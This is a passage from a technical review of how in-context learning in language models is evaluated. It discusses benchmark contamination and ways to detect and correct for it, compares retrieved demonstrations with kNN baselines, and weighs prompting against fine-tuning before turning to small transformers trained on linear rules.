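| Dataset | Task | Majority baseline | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC | Central bank's policy stance | 49.4 | 55.2 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| NewsMet | Literal or metaphorical headline | 52.3 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
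| CREPE | False assumptions in questions | 72.8 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 62.2 |
| NLI4Wills | Validity of statements in wills | 55.7 | 5.1 | 28.2 | 36.5 |

A score of 5.1% with three labels suggests that davinci-002 misinterpreted the question or the labels, which could happen whether or not other tasks were contaminated. The finding for the strongest models therefore depends on their failure on three unusual tasks.

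The extraction test makes this worse, because it can flag a capable model that has never seen the dataset. For film reviews, the model was asked for examples of sentiment analysis with positive and negative labels. These didn't have to match real examples, so a model that could follow the request could make them up. Excluding the flagged pairs therefore tends to remove the cases in which the model was best at the task.

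Instruction tuning could also explain why later versions of GPT-3 did better. Li and Flanigan reject this because davinci-002 beat davinci-001 on the datasets from before 2021 but did worse on the newer ones. Their tables show this decline only when the prompts had no demonstrations. The average on the seven newer datasets fell from 46.0% to 40.8% without demonstrations, but rose from 47.9% to 53.4% with them.

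Li and Flanigan's evidence from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, has a similar problem. Alpaca's accuracy on film reviews was 14.6 points higher than LLaMA's, averaged over prompts with and without demonstrations, and they connect this with the eight sentiment examples in Alpaca's data. But both models scored about 93% with demonstrations. The whole improvement was on prompts without demonstrations, where a model also benefits from knowing how to answer an instruction.

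Small test sets explain little of the gap. On the smallest of the newer datasets, with 229 items, a model had to beat the baseline by nearly 8 points to count as significantly better. Two of the 51 pairs narrowly missed the threshold for their datasets, and at the more usual 95% level three pairs would have succeeded instead of one. However, the smallest test sets overall, with 56 to 100 items, are among the older ones, where the models did well. A more serious statistical problem is that the 56 later pairs come from only seven datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 56 independent observations.

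### Remembered queries and accuracy on Spider

On Spider, Li and Flanigan first asked for a query without describing the database. If a model still produced the right table and column names, they concluded that it must have seen them in training. They then supplied the description and measured accuracy. Models with more exact matches were also more accurate, with a correlation that the text gives as R = 0.88 and a figure as R² = 0.88. (The second would mean an R of 0.94.)

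Some of the names in Spider's queries are easy to guess, though. For the question "how many singers do we have?", the correct query counts the rows of a table called "singer". A model that is better at SQL will guess more of these queries and also be more accurate, even if it has never seen Spider. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from contamination.

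### How far the result extends

Failure to beat a majority baseline on legal wills doesn't predict failure on NER or summarisation. In NER, the most common label for a word is "not an entity", so a majority baseline has an F1 of zero. GPT-3 scored about 60 on CoNLL-2003 with eight labelled sentences. In summarisation, readers liked its summaries of articles written after its training. Contamination may have contributed to both results.

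The models are also old. The newest is a version of GPT-3.5-turbo from March 2023. There are exceptions even in that generation. Llama-2 models identified the authors of private messages significantly better than the majority baseline, although those messages can't have been in their training data. Later research has concentrated on finding contamination that older methods miss and measuring how much it raises scores.

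### Test items in different words

A search for matching words can't find a training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such an item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched for semantic duplicates in all of Olmo 3's public fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its public pretraining data. A program found the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

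Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set taken from programming contests. Olmo 3's developers had filtered the data, but such filters catch few of these duplicates. GPT-3's rule of matching 13 words would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones, and no other single method the researchers tried removed more than 6.5%.

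Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half and by just as much on the other half. The model had never seen the other half, so it must have learned how this kind of puzzle works. Much of the inflation in scores from leaked test items can therefore be task contamination. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but guessing gives 24%, so the model may have been too weak at those for any transfer to show.

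Rewritten versions of logic-grid puzzles didn't help and sometimes lowered scores, but rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half and by 12 on a separate Python test, which suggests a broader improvement in programming.

A more realistic experiment mixed 500 rewritten MuSR puzzles into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. Three models each scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the puzzles. There were four versions of each puzzle, which matches the rate of duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for a typical MBPP item. But with 125 puzzles duplicated at once, one in twenty training examples was a MuSR puzzle. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without the puzzles got worse during training. None of the benchmarks involved NER or summarisation.

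### Using demonstrations to detect contamination

Without access to the training data, researchers can look for traces of it in a model's probabilities. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, do this with a method called CoDeC. It measures how probable the model finds a text on its own, and then how probable it finds the same text after another one from the same dataset. With an unfamiliar dataset, the extra text usually helps, because it reveals the style and format. With a dataset from training, it adds little and tends to disrupt remembered sequences. The contamination score is the share of texts that become less probable:

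```
score(D) = share of texts x in D for which
           log p(x | another text from D) < log p(x)
```

Here log p is averaged over the tokens of x. In tests on 13 models with known training data, a dataset from training scored higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time. For three older methods, the figure was between 76% and 90%. Many of the training datasets contained a different kind of text from the unseen ones, such as Wikipedia articles rather than maths problems, which might have made them easier to separate. Fine-tuning experiments reduce that worry, because training a model on any of ten datasets, including ones it had not seen before, raised that dataset's score above 90%.

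Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning of contamination and one below 60% as no evidence of it. A high score doesn't prove that the test set itself was in the training data, because CoDeC can't distinguish leaked test items from training on closely related material. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, for example, a model also got a high score on other MMLU questions. CoDeC can also be run on questions without their answers, and a high score then doesn't show that the model saw the answers.

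Most of the more than 40 recent models tested with CoDeC scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks, and the largest models generally had very low scores. The one clear false alarm was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset because its chat training makes it tend to break off ordinary text and start a dialogue.

The effect of demonstrations on memory is still unclear. Niu et al. cite Golchin and colleagues (2024), who found that when few-shot prompting beats zero-shot prompting, performance correlates very strongly with memorisation. Demonstrations may therefore help a model recall an answer even if they make the question's text less probable.

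### Correcting a contaminated score

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers contaminate their models on purpose. The developer inserts some test items into the training data a known number of times and observes how this changes the model's probabilities. From this, a program estimates the chance m that the model has memorised any other test item. A second model helps to estimate the chance c that the answer would have been right without contamination. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

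```
corrected score = average over items of  m × c + (1 − m) × y
```

A right answer with m = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.46 instead of 1.

They tested this on pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data included test items, so the clean model supplies the true score. In simulated MMLU tests, 30% of the items were contaminated. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

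| Contaminated items | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Hard ones, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well for heavy, random contamination and is unnecessary for light contamination. A simpler version that uses only m needs about ten inserted items. Both versions require the developer's cooperation, and the experiments covered only exact copies.

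The method also deliberately leaves task contamination in the score. If training on some test items makes a model better at others, that improvement counts as real generalisation, so the 20-point improvement on unseen MuSR puzzles needs no correction. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model can do a task, but not for showing that it learned the task from its prompt.

### CoNLL-2003 and the summarisation datasets

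There is direct evidence that some models were trained on at least part of CoNLL-2003. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) show that ChatGPT and two coding models, GitHub Copilot and WizardCoder, can reproduce the beginning of its training split. They argue that a model that has seen the training split can still be compared with taggers trained on it, but that its results can't be called zero-shot or few-shot. They therefore question several papers that tested GPT-3 or ChatGPT on the dataset. *CoNLL#* (2024), which corrects errors in the test set, also says that current NER models likely saw the data in pretraining, but that the consequences are open to debate.

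The first lines of a dataset are the most likely to appear in tutorials, so reproducing them doesn't show that a model saw the rest. Sainz and colleagues propose a better measure, the share of all examples that a model can reproduce when given the ones just before. But a model that reproduces none may still have gained something from training on the dataset.

The NER scores are evidence against wholesale recall of the test labels. GPT-4o scored only 67.53 on CoNLL-2003 with no demonstrations, and a model that had memorised the answers would have done far better. It may still have learned what "miscellaneous" covers from the training split or the annotation guidelines. The ACE2005 guidelines, which include worked examples, are public even though the dataset requires a licence. GPT-3's F1 of 45 on ACE2005 with random demonstrations suggests that it gained little from the guidelines, if it saw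 them at all.

Sainz and colleagues list CNN/Daily Mail, a summarisation dataset, among those whose source text may be in web training data. This is a more serious problem for summarisation than for NER, because the reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and XSum come from the same web pages as the articles, so a copy of the page can contain both. GPT-3's low ROUGE scores make it unlikely that it recalled many of these summaries.

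There is better evidence that models were trained to summarise than that reference summaries leaked into their training data. T0 was trained on both collections, and the Flan data used to train Olmo 3's base model very likely includes summarisation. Testing on new articles, as in the 2022 reader study, doesn't rule out earlier training on summarisation.

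## Retrieved examples, long prompts and fine-tuning compared on the same data

Contamination puts labelled examples into a model's training data, but researchers also supply them at test time, often choosing them from a much larger set than the prompt contains. GPT-NER used demonstration retrieval, which meant searching the whole CoNLL-2003 training set for examples similar to each test sentence. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared retrieval with long prompts of random examples and with fine-tuning. Retrieval helped greatly in short prompts but much less in long ones. They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model itself can find similar examples in them. If so, a much simpler program that looks up similar examples might do nearly as well.

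### From one demonstration to 2,000

Five of the six datasets involve classification. Two of them contain the same TREC questions, sorted by the kind of answer they call for, with 6 broad labels in one and 50 fine ones in the other. NLU, Banking-77 and Clinic-150 sort requests by what the user wants, with 68, 77 and 151 labels. The sixth dataset is SAMSum, the collection of chat conversations with short summaries. The models had about 7 billion weights and included three versions of Llama-2, with context windows of roughly 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens.

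For classification, the software allowed only valid labels as answers, so extra demonstrations couldn't raise accuracy just by preventing invalid answers. Increasing the number of random demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 still raised the 80,000-token Llama-2's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the prompts didn't list the labels, and 10 demonstrations can show at most 10 of Banking-77's 77 labels.

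Bertsch and colleagues mainly used BM25, a word-matching search method, for retrieval. The table shows each method's best result, measured by accuracy for the classification datasets and BERTScore for SAMSum. The smaller window held between 100 and 162 classification examples, and the larger one held up to 2,000.

| Dataset | Random, 4k window | Retrieved, 4k window | Random, 80k window | Retrieved, 80k window |
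|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 82.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 56.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |
| SAMSum | 79.8 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 |

On four of the five classification datasets, a short prompt of retrieved examples did better than a prompt with many times as many random ones. The advantage of retrieval shrinks as prompts get longer. On Banking-77 it was 51.5 points with one demonstration and 4.9 with 1,500. A single random example will seldom have the right label out of 77, whereas the most similar customer query often does. A random selection of 1,500 contains about 20 examples per label, so it will usually include some similar ones. (Each test used 250 items, which gives an accuracy of 90% a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the smaller differences in the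 table mean little.)

Retrieval barely changed scores on SAMSum, and it slightly lowered the best score for four of the five models. This makes sense because similar conversations need different summaries, whereas customers with the same problem need the same label. Demonstrations can show how long and formal a summary should be, but random ones do that just as well.

Long prompts were also less sensitive to order. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. However, grouping the examples by label hurt performance, lowering one model's score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. Two much larger models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off fairly early on the same dataset. Their answers weren't restricted to valid labels, and part of their improvement came from producing fewer invalid ones.

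### The restricted-attention test

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, so when it reaches the 500th demonstration in a prompt, it can use the 499 before it. Long prompts might help because the model compares the demonstrations with one another and infers what separates one label from another. Alternatively, these comparisons may matter little, and the model may simply pick out the relevant demonstrations when it reaches the test item.

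Bertsch and colleagues tested this by cutting most of the links between demonstrations while letting the test item draw on all of them. They divided 500 Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50:

| What each demonstration could draw on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier demonstrations | 80.0 |
| Its own block | 18.7 |
| Its own block and the first block | 62.2 |
| Its own block, the first block and the two before its own | 77.5 |

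The last arrangement lost only 2.5 points. With blocks of fewer than 10 examples, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the model needs some neighbouring examples to make sense of each one. Above that size, adding more blocks helped much more than letting each example draw on more of the others. The researchers conclude that the model mostly retrieves relevant examples from the prompt and doesn't learn a better boundary between the labels.

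The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. In the last arrangement, a demonstration could still draw on up to 199 others, a large share of the 500. Information can also travel further in stages, because each layer of a model passes on what the previous layer collected. The test item could also combine weak evidence from hundreds of examples instead of finding a few close matches, and the experiment wouldn't distinguish between the two.

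### Predicting from the nearest labels

Researchers should test claims about retrieved demonstrations against a baseline that uses the same examples without a language model, usually k-nearest-neighbour classification (kNN). This method turns every text into a vector, finds the k labelled texts most similar to the test item, and predicts their most common label. With k = 1, it copies the nearest text's label. In a weighted vote, each neighbour counts in proportion to its similarity.

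Suppose a bank's customer writes "My new card hasn't turned up", and these are the five nearest labelled messages:

| Labelled message | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| My card still isn't here | card missing | 0.90 |
| I'm waiting for the card you posted | card missing | 0.84 |
| How long does delivery take? | delivery time | 0.58 |
| When do cards usually arrive? | delivery time | 0.56 |
| Can I choose a delivery date? | delivery time | 0.50 |

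A plain vote wrongly gives "delivery time", by three to two. The weighted vote gives "card missing", by 1.74 to 1.64, and copying the nearest label gives the same answer. If a language model also answered "card missing" after seeing the same five messages, that would not be evidence that it had understood the customer.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, made this comparison on six datasets. They gave the same retrieved examples to a plain kNN vote, to logistic regression (a simple classifier, trained afresh on those few examples) and to three language models. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

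| Dataset | kNN vote | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| News Category | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

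On AG News the language models were about as accurate as the vote and mostly gave the same answers. On SST-2 they were far more accurate, but that isn't evidence of learning from the examples either, because GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 with both one example and thirty. Its accuracy there evidently came from what it had already learned about film reviews. More examples did help on SemEval-2019, where GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.58 with one example to 0.74 with thirty and stayed well above both simple classifiers.

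A few-shot score needs to beat both the kNN score, which comes from a vote among the examples without the model, and the zero-shot score, which comes from the model alone. Otherwise, it doesn't suggest that the model has learned anything from the examples beyond what the vote captures.

In a study of political texts, a kNN vote over the retrieved examples achieved much of the improvement that retrieval gave a language model. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave language models written definitions of each category, with or without retrieved examples. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, 20 retrieved examples raised the F1 of Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model, from 0.55 to 0.77. For sentences from party manifestos, 8 examples raised it from 0.40 to 0.55. The kNN vote recovered between 74% and 93% of these gains.

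Giving the model two similar examples from each of the 49 manifesto categories, 98 in all, produced an F1 of 0.51, lower than with the eight nearest examples. The nearest eight come from fewer categories, so their labels reveal more about the answer. Conversely, when Long and colleagues used only examples from wrong classes, similar examples did more harm than random ones.

High accuracy with retrieved examples therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the definitions in its prompt. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral no examples and attached each definition to a different category name, its answers followed the new definitions only 3% to 13% of the time. Relabelling the retrieved examples to match the new definitions raised that share substantially. The same may hold for annotation guidelines in NER.

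Prior knowledge matters less when the task is an arbitrary logical rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) tested models on Boolean functions, which turn a row of yes-or-no values into one yes or no. The large models did at least as well as a nearest-neighbour program, and GPT-4 did slightly better. The researchers also found parts of GPT-2 that located the most similar earlier input and attended to its label.

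### The copying effect

Examples similar to the test input can also mislead a model. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to repeat the label of a very similar demonstration. In one test, a customer wrote that a music player might be cool but wasn't worth the price, and one demonstration was a similar complaint about price. GPT-J answered "terrible" when that demonstration was labelled "terrible", and "great" when its label was changed to "great".

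To measure copying, the experiment put the test review itself among the demonstrations, sometimes with the wrong label. GPT-J gave the label attached to the copy 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. The wrong-label results are stronger evidence of copying. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J was right about 84% of the time on these reviews, so without copying it would have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time.

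The scoring method may exaggerate the copying effect. Lyu and colleagues used the channel method here, which depends on the probability of the review. A model assigns a higher probability to a text when the same text has just appeared after the same label. Copying was weaker when Kossen and colleagues repeated test reviews in the prompt and used ordinary scoring.

Copying affects how the random-label experiments should be interpreted. Random labels did little harm to GPT-J's performance when the demonstrations were chosen at random, as Min and colleagues had found, but they did a great deal of harm when the nearest demonstrations were used. A test with random demonstrations can therefore miss a strong dependence on labels that appears with retrieval.

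For this reason, a method that retrieves unlabelled sentences and gives them random labels can do worse than no demonstrations. On the customer reviews, GPT-J scored 73.2% without demonstrations and 62.1% with the nearest sentences and random labels. Z-ICL avoids this by using the sentence next to each retrieved one and replacing the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". It scored 80.1% without labelled examples.

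Fine-tuning can make models more likely to copy from the examples in their prompts. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied models fine-tuned with worked examples in their prompts, on translation, database queries and a related task. Models trained with examples similar to the input tended to copy from the prompt and did worse on inputs that had no similar examples. Models trained with random examples gained little when given similar ones. Training with a mix of similar and random examples solved both problems.

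### Labelled examples that the shot count leaves out

A "five-shot" method needs 10,000 labels if a program picks the five demonstrations for each test item from 10,000 labelled examples. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) already used this kind of retrieval, selecting the 64 nearest training questions for each test question in Natural Questions. The practice is still common. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (Song, Li and Xu, 2026) reports "8-shot" results in which a program finds 20 candidates in the whole labelled collection and a second model picks the best eight. The method raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points over ordinary retrieval, but neither would be possible with only eight labelled examples.

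The same problem affects claims that a method needs no training. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) reports that retrieved demonstrations match or beat several fine-tuned systems on Banking-77 and similar datasets "without additional tuning" of the retriever or the language model. This result is useful to anyone who already has labelled data to retrieve from, but it isn't evidence that a model can learn 77 categories from a handful of examples.

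Researchers can also use labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish tuned few-shot learning, where the researcher tries out prompts on a large validation set, from true few-shot learning, where only the few examples are available. They gave nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, five examples of each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they tried to choose the best of about 12 wordings using only the five examples.

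The main method for choosing prompts was cross-validation, which hides one example at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, as judged on held-out data. For most model sizes, cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of doing better than a random choice. With the largest GPT-3, it found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

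Perez and colleagues therefore argue that a tuned few-shot method should be compared with a supervised method trained on all the same data, including the validation examples. For example, if someone used 1,000 labelled examples to choose the wording of a prompt with 5 demonstrations, that prompt should be compared with a classifier trained on all 1,005 examples.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

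Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning or prompting makes better use of a small set of examples. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear advantage for fine-tuning. Its method, T-Few, starts from T0, an 11-billion-weight model trained on many tasks. T-Few leaves T0's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. On nine datasets from kinds of task absent from T0's training, with 20 to 70 examples each, T-Few scored 72.4%. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored 66.6% with the same number of examples in its prompt.

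However, T0 scored 66.9% on these datasets with no examples. It matched a model 16 times its size mostly because of its earlier training on other tasks, and fine-tuning on the new examples added 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues also developed their method on the same nine datasets, though with a smaller version of T0. Their result on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, is cleaner because the test answers are hidden and nobody could tune a method on them. T-Few scored 75.8%, GPT-3 62.7% and people 73.5%.

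*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods on the same models, seven sizes of the open OPT family. It uses 16 examples of each task, either as demonstrations or for fine-tuning. Earlier studies that suggested prompted models cope better with unusual data had compared a huge prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. The paper tests the OPT models on natural language inference, including problems designed to catch models that rely only on shared words.

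Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on ordinary test items. On the trick items, fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight model beat prompting it by 11 points after training on one dataset and by 8 after training on another, but the two methods were level with 30 billion weights. These figures depend on which version of the model the researchers keep from the fine-tuning run, and choosing a good one also requires labelled examples. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 labelled trick items were enough to choose one in a test where they fine-tuned on 128 examples. Those 50 labels would be a large addition in a comparison that allows each method only 16 examples.

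Bertsch and colleagues used more data and found that, given few examples, prompting Llama-2 generally beat fine-tuning it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the accuracy of long prompts. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, usually gave the highest accuracy, but it used far more examples than fit in a prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

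They kept whichever version of each fine-tuned model did best on the test items. This gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage, which makes the wins for prompting more convincing. But they also replaced the model's output layer with a new one that scores the labels directly. Mosbach and colleagues found that, with 16 examples, keeping the original layer and training the model to answer in words works better, so the new layer may explain part of prompting's early lead. The fine-tuning experiments also left out SAMSum, so they don't show how the methods compare on summarisation.

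A study with artificial languages helps explain the conflict. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented grammars that produce strings of symbols, so no model could have seen the task before. They gave 18 open models the same strings either in the prompt or as training data. A model succeeded if it assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error.

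Fine-tuning outperformed prompting in most models when the test strings came from the same language as the examples, and its lead grew with the number of examples. When the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules for the test, the two methods performed equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. Prompting was much more sensitive to the choice of symbols and worked worst with tokens rare in pretraining.

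The models differed greatly in how well they learned from a prompt. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B were among the best, and prompting them worked almost as well as fine-tuning them. Bertsch and colleagues used nearly the same models, while Mosbach and colleagues used OPT models, which were only moderately good at learning from a prompt. The choice of model therefore probably explains a good part of the disagreement between the two studies.

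In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw simple conclusions from invented facts. For example, given that "femp are more dangerous than glon", it should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. It usually could when the facts were in the prompt, and it was nearly perfect on a set of invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on the same celebrities, it scored almost zero when the question reversed the order of name and description.

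This weakness of fine-tuning concerns facts more than tasks. The prompted model could already reverse a comparison and had the fact in its prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model had to retrieve the fact from its weights. When Lampinen and colleagues added model-written rephrasings and conclusions to the training data, fine-tuning did as well as prompting and often better.

There is less evidence on summarisation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples from XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail and on reviews of scientific papers, the fine-tuned model got lower ROUGE-L scores than the original model given one to four demonstrations. In their tests on paraphrase detection and natural language inference, fine-tuning helped even on new datasets. This difference between tasks is plausible,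 because a fine-tuned classifier can keep using the same few labels, whereas a model trained on XSum has learned to write one-sentence BBC summaries. A low ROUGE score on CNN's highlights may only mean that the model kept that style.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same version of the same model for both methods. Otherwise the result may reflect differences in size or earlier training, as with T0 and GPT-3. A general conclusion also requires testing more than one model, because models differ so much in how well they learn from prompts.

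Both methods should also get the same labelled examples, counting every label that affected the result, including those in the collection a retriever searches, in the validation set used to choose the prompt's wording, and in the examples used to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues point out that their retrieval results don't meet this condition, because the stated number of examples counts only those in the prompt.

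Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because fine-tuning involves adjusting learning rates and training lengths, while prompting involves adjusting wordings and example orders. Ghosh and colleagues compared each method at its best setting and criticised earlier work that fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data. A reasonable alternative is to give both methods the same number of trial runs on the same validation examples.

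The last condition is the computation needed to use the system, which no study here held equal. Liu and colleagues estimate that one prediction takes GPT-3 about 1,300 times as much computation as T-Few. The demonstrations in the prompt account for a factor of roughly 40, and the difference between the models for a factor of 32. If both methods used the same model, only the factor of 40 would remain.

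Their rule of thumb for models like GPT-3 is that each token takes about 2N arithmetic operations to read and 6N to train on, where N is the number of weights. With 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens, and 1,000 training steps on 8 examples of 103 tokens:

```
extra cost per prompted prediction = 2N × 41 × 98         ≈ 8,000N
cost of fine-tuning, paid once     = 6N × 1,000 × 8 × 103 ≈ 4,900,000N
predictions until fine-tuning pays = 4,900,000 / 8,000    ≈ 600
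```

Storing the model's internal results for the demonstrations means it processes the demonstrations only once. Prompting could then use less total compute than fine-tuning over many more predictions, although each prediction still takes some compute to draw on a long stored prompt. Storage works only if every test item gets the same demonstrations, so it rules out retrieval. On Banking-77, doing without retrieval loses 4.9 points with 1,500 examples, and far more with only a few.

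## Small models whose training tasks are fully known

Nobody can list every task in the web text that a large language model trains on, so even a fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning can't show whether a task was new to the model. Researchers who need to be certain train small transformers instead (transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models). A program generates the training data, usually numbers that follow a mathematical rule, so the researchers know exactly which rules the model has seen. In these experiments, models learn new rules from their prompts, but mostly rules of the same kind as those in their training data.

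### Two accounts of in-context learning

In the task-selection account, the model picks out a task it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of biographies, which often state a person's nationality after the name. A model that has read many of them can continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In effect it computes

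```
p(y | x, D) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | D)      with p(t | D) ∝ p(D | t) · p(t)
```

where D stands for the demonstrations and t for a task. The prior p(t) is the weight that training has given to a task before the model sees any demonstrations, and p(D | t) measures how well the task fits them. If p(t) is zero, p(t | D) stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the sum settles on the right task as examples accumulate, but they assume that the task is one of those behind the pretraining data.

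In the learning-procedure account, the model runs a general method such as regression on the demonstrations, so it can fit a rule it has never seen. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that transformers can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while keeping its coefficients small. It also finds that trained transformers' predictions closely match those of such methods.

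Suppose a model has trained only on the rules y = x, y = 2x and y = 5x, equally often, with some random noise of variance σ² = 0.25 added to y. The prompt contains two examples of a new rule, y = 3x: (1, 3) and (2, 6). The two accounts estimate the slope w as follows, where Eᵢ is the total squared error of known rule i on the examples:

```
selection:         w = Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)
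ridge regression:  w = Σ xy / (Σ x² + σ²) = 15 / 5.25 = 2.86
```

The squared errors are 20 for y = x, 5 for y = 2x and 20 for y = 5x. Selection therefore gives almost all the weight to y = 2x and predicts 20 for x = 10, while ridge regression predicts 28.6. A third example, (3, 9), would raise the ridge prediction to 29.5, but selection would put even more weight on y = 2x and still wrongly predict 20.

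Success on some new rules is consistent with both accounts. Given examples of y = 3.5x, a model that selects among known rules would give y = 2x and y = 5x equal weight, and their average is exactly y = 3.5x. A single success on a new task is therefore weak evidence, so researchers average results over many new tasks.

The accounts are also more similar than they seem, because the sum over tasks becomes ridge regression when the prior is a normal distribution over all possible slopes. The experiments therefore test whether a model's prior covers only the tasks it trained on or the whole family they came from.

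### How many training tasks it takes

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear rules with 20 coefficients. Each of the 32 million training prompts used a new random set of coefficients, as did each test prompt. On a scale where always answering zero gives an average error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Using the best of the 32 million training rules would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model can't have been looking up a remembered rule. A model trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although the best of those rules would have given an error of 0.5.

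Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the number of training tasks at which this ability appears. Their rules had eight coefficients, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. They varied the number of distinct rules up to about a million but kept the total number of training prompts the same.

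With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the selection formula, doing very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With more training rules, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression. It began to beat the selection formula on new rules, but did slightly worse than it could have on the training rules.

The researchers then trained for longer on the same rules. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, this made the model more like the selection formula, but above the threshold it made the model more like ridge regression, even though ridge regression didn't minimise the error the model was being trained to reduce. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible rules.

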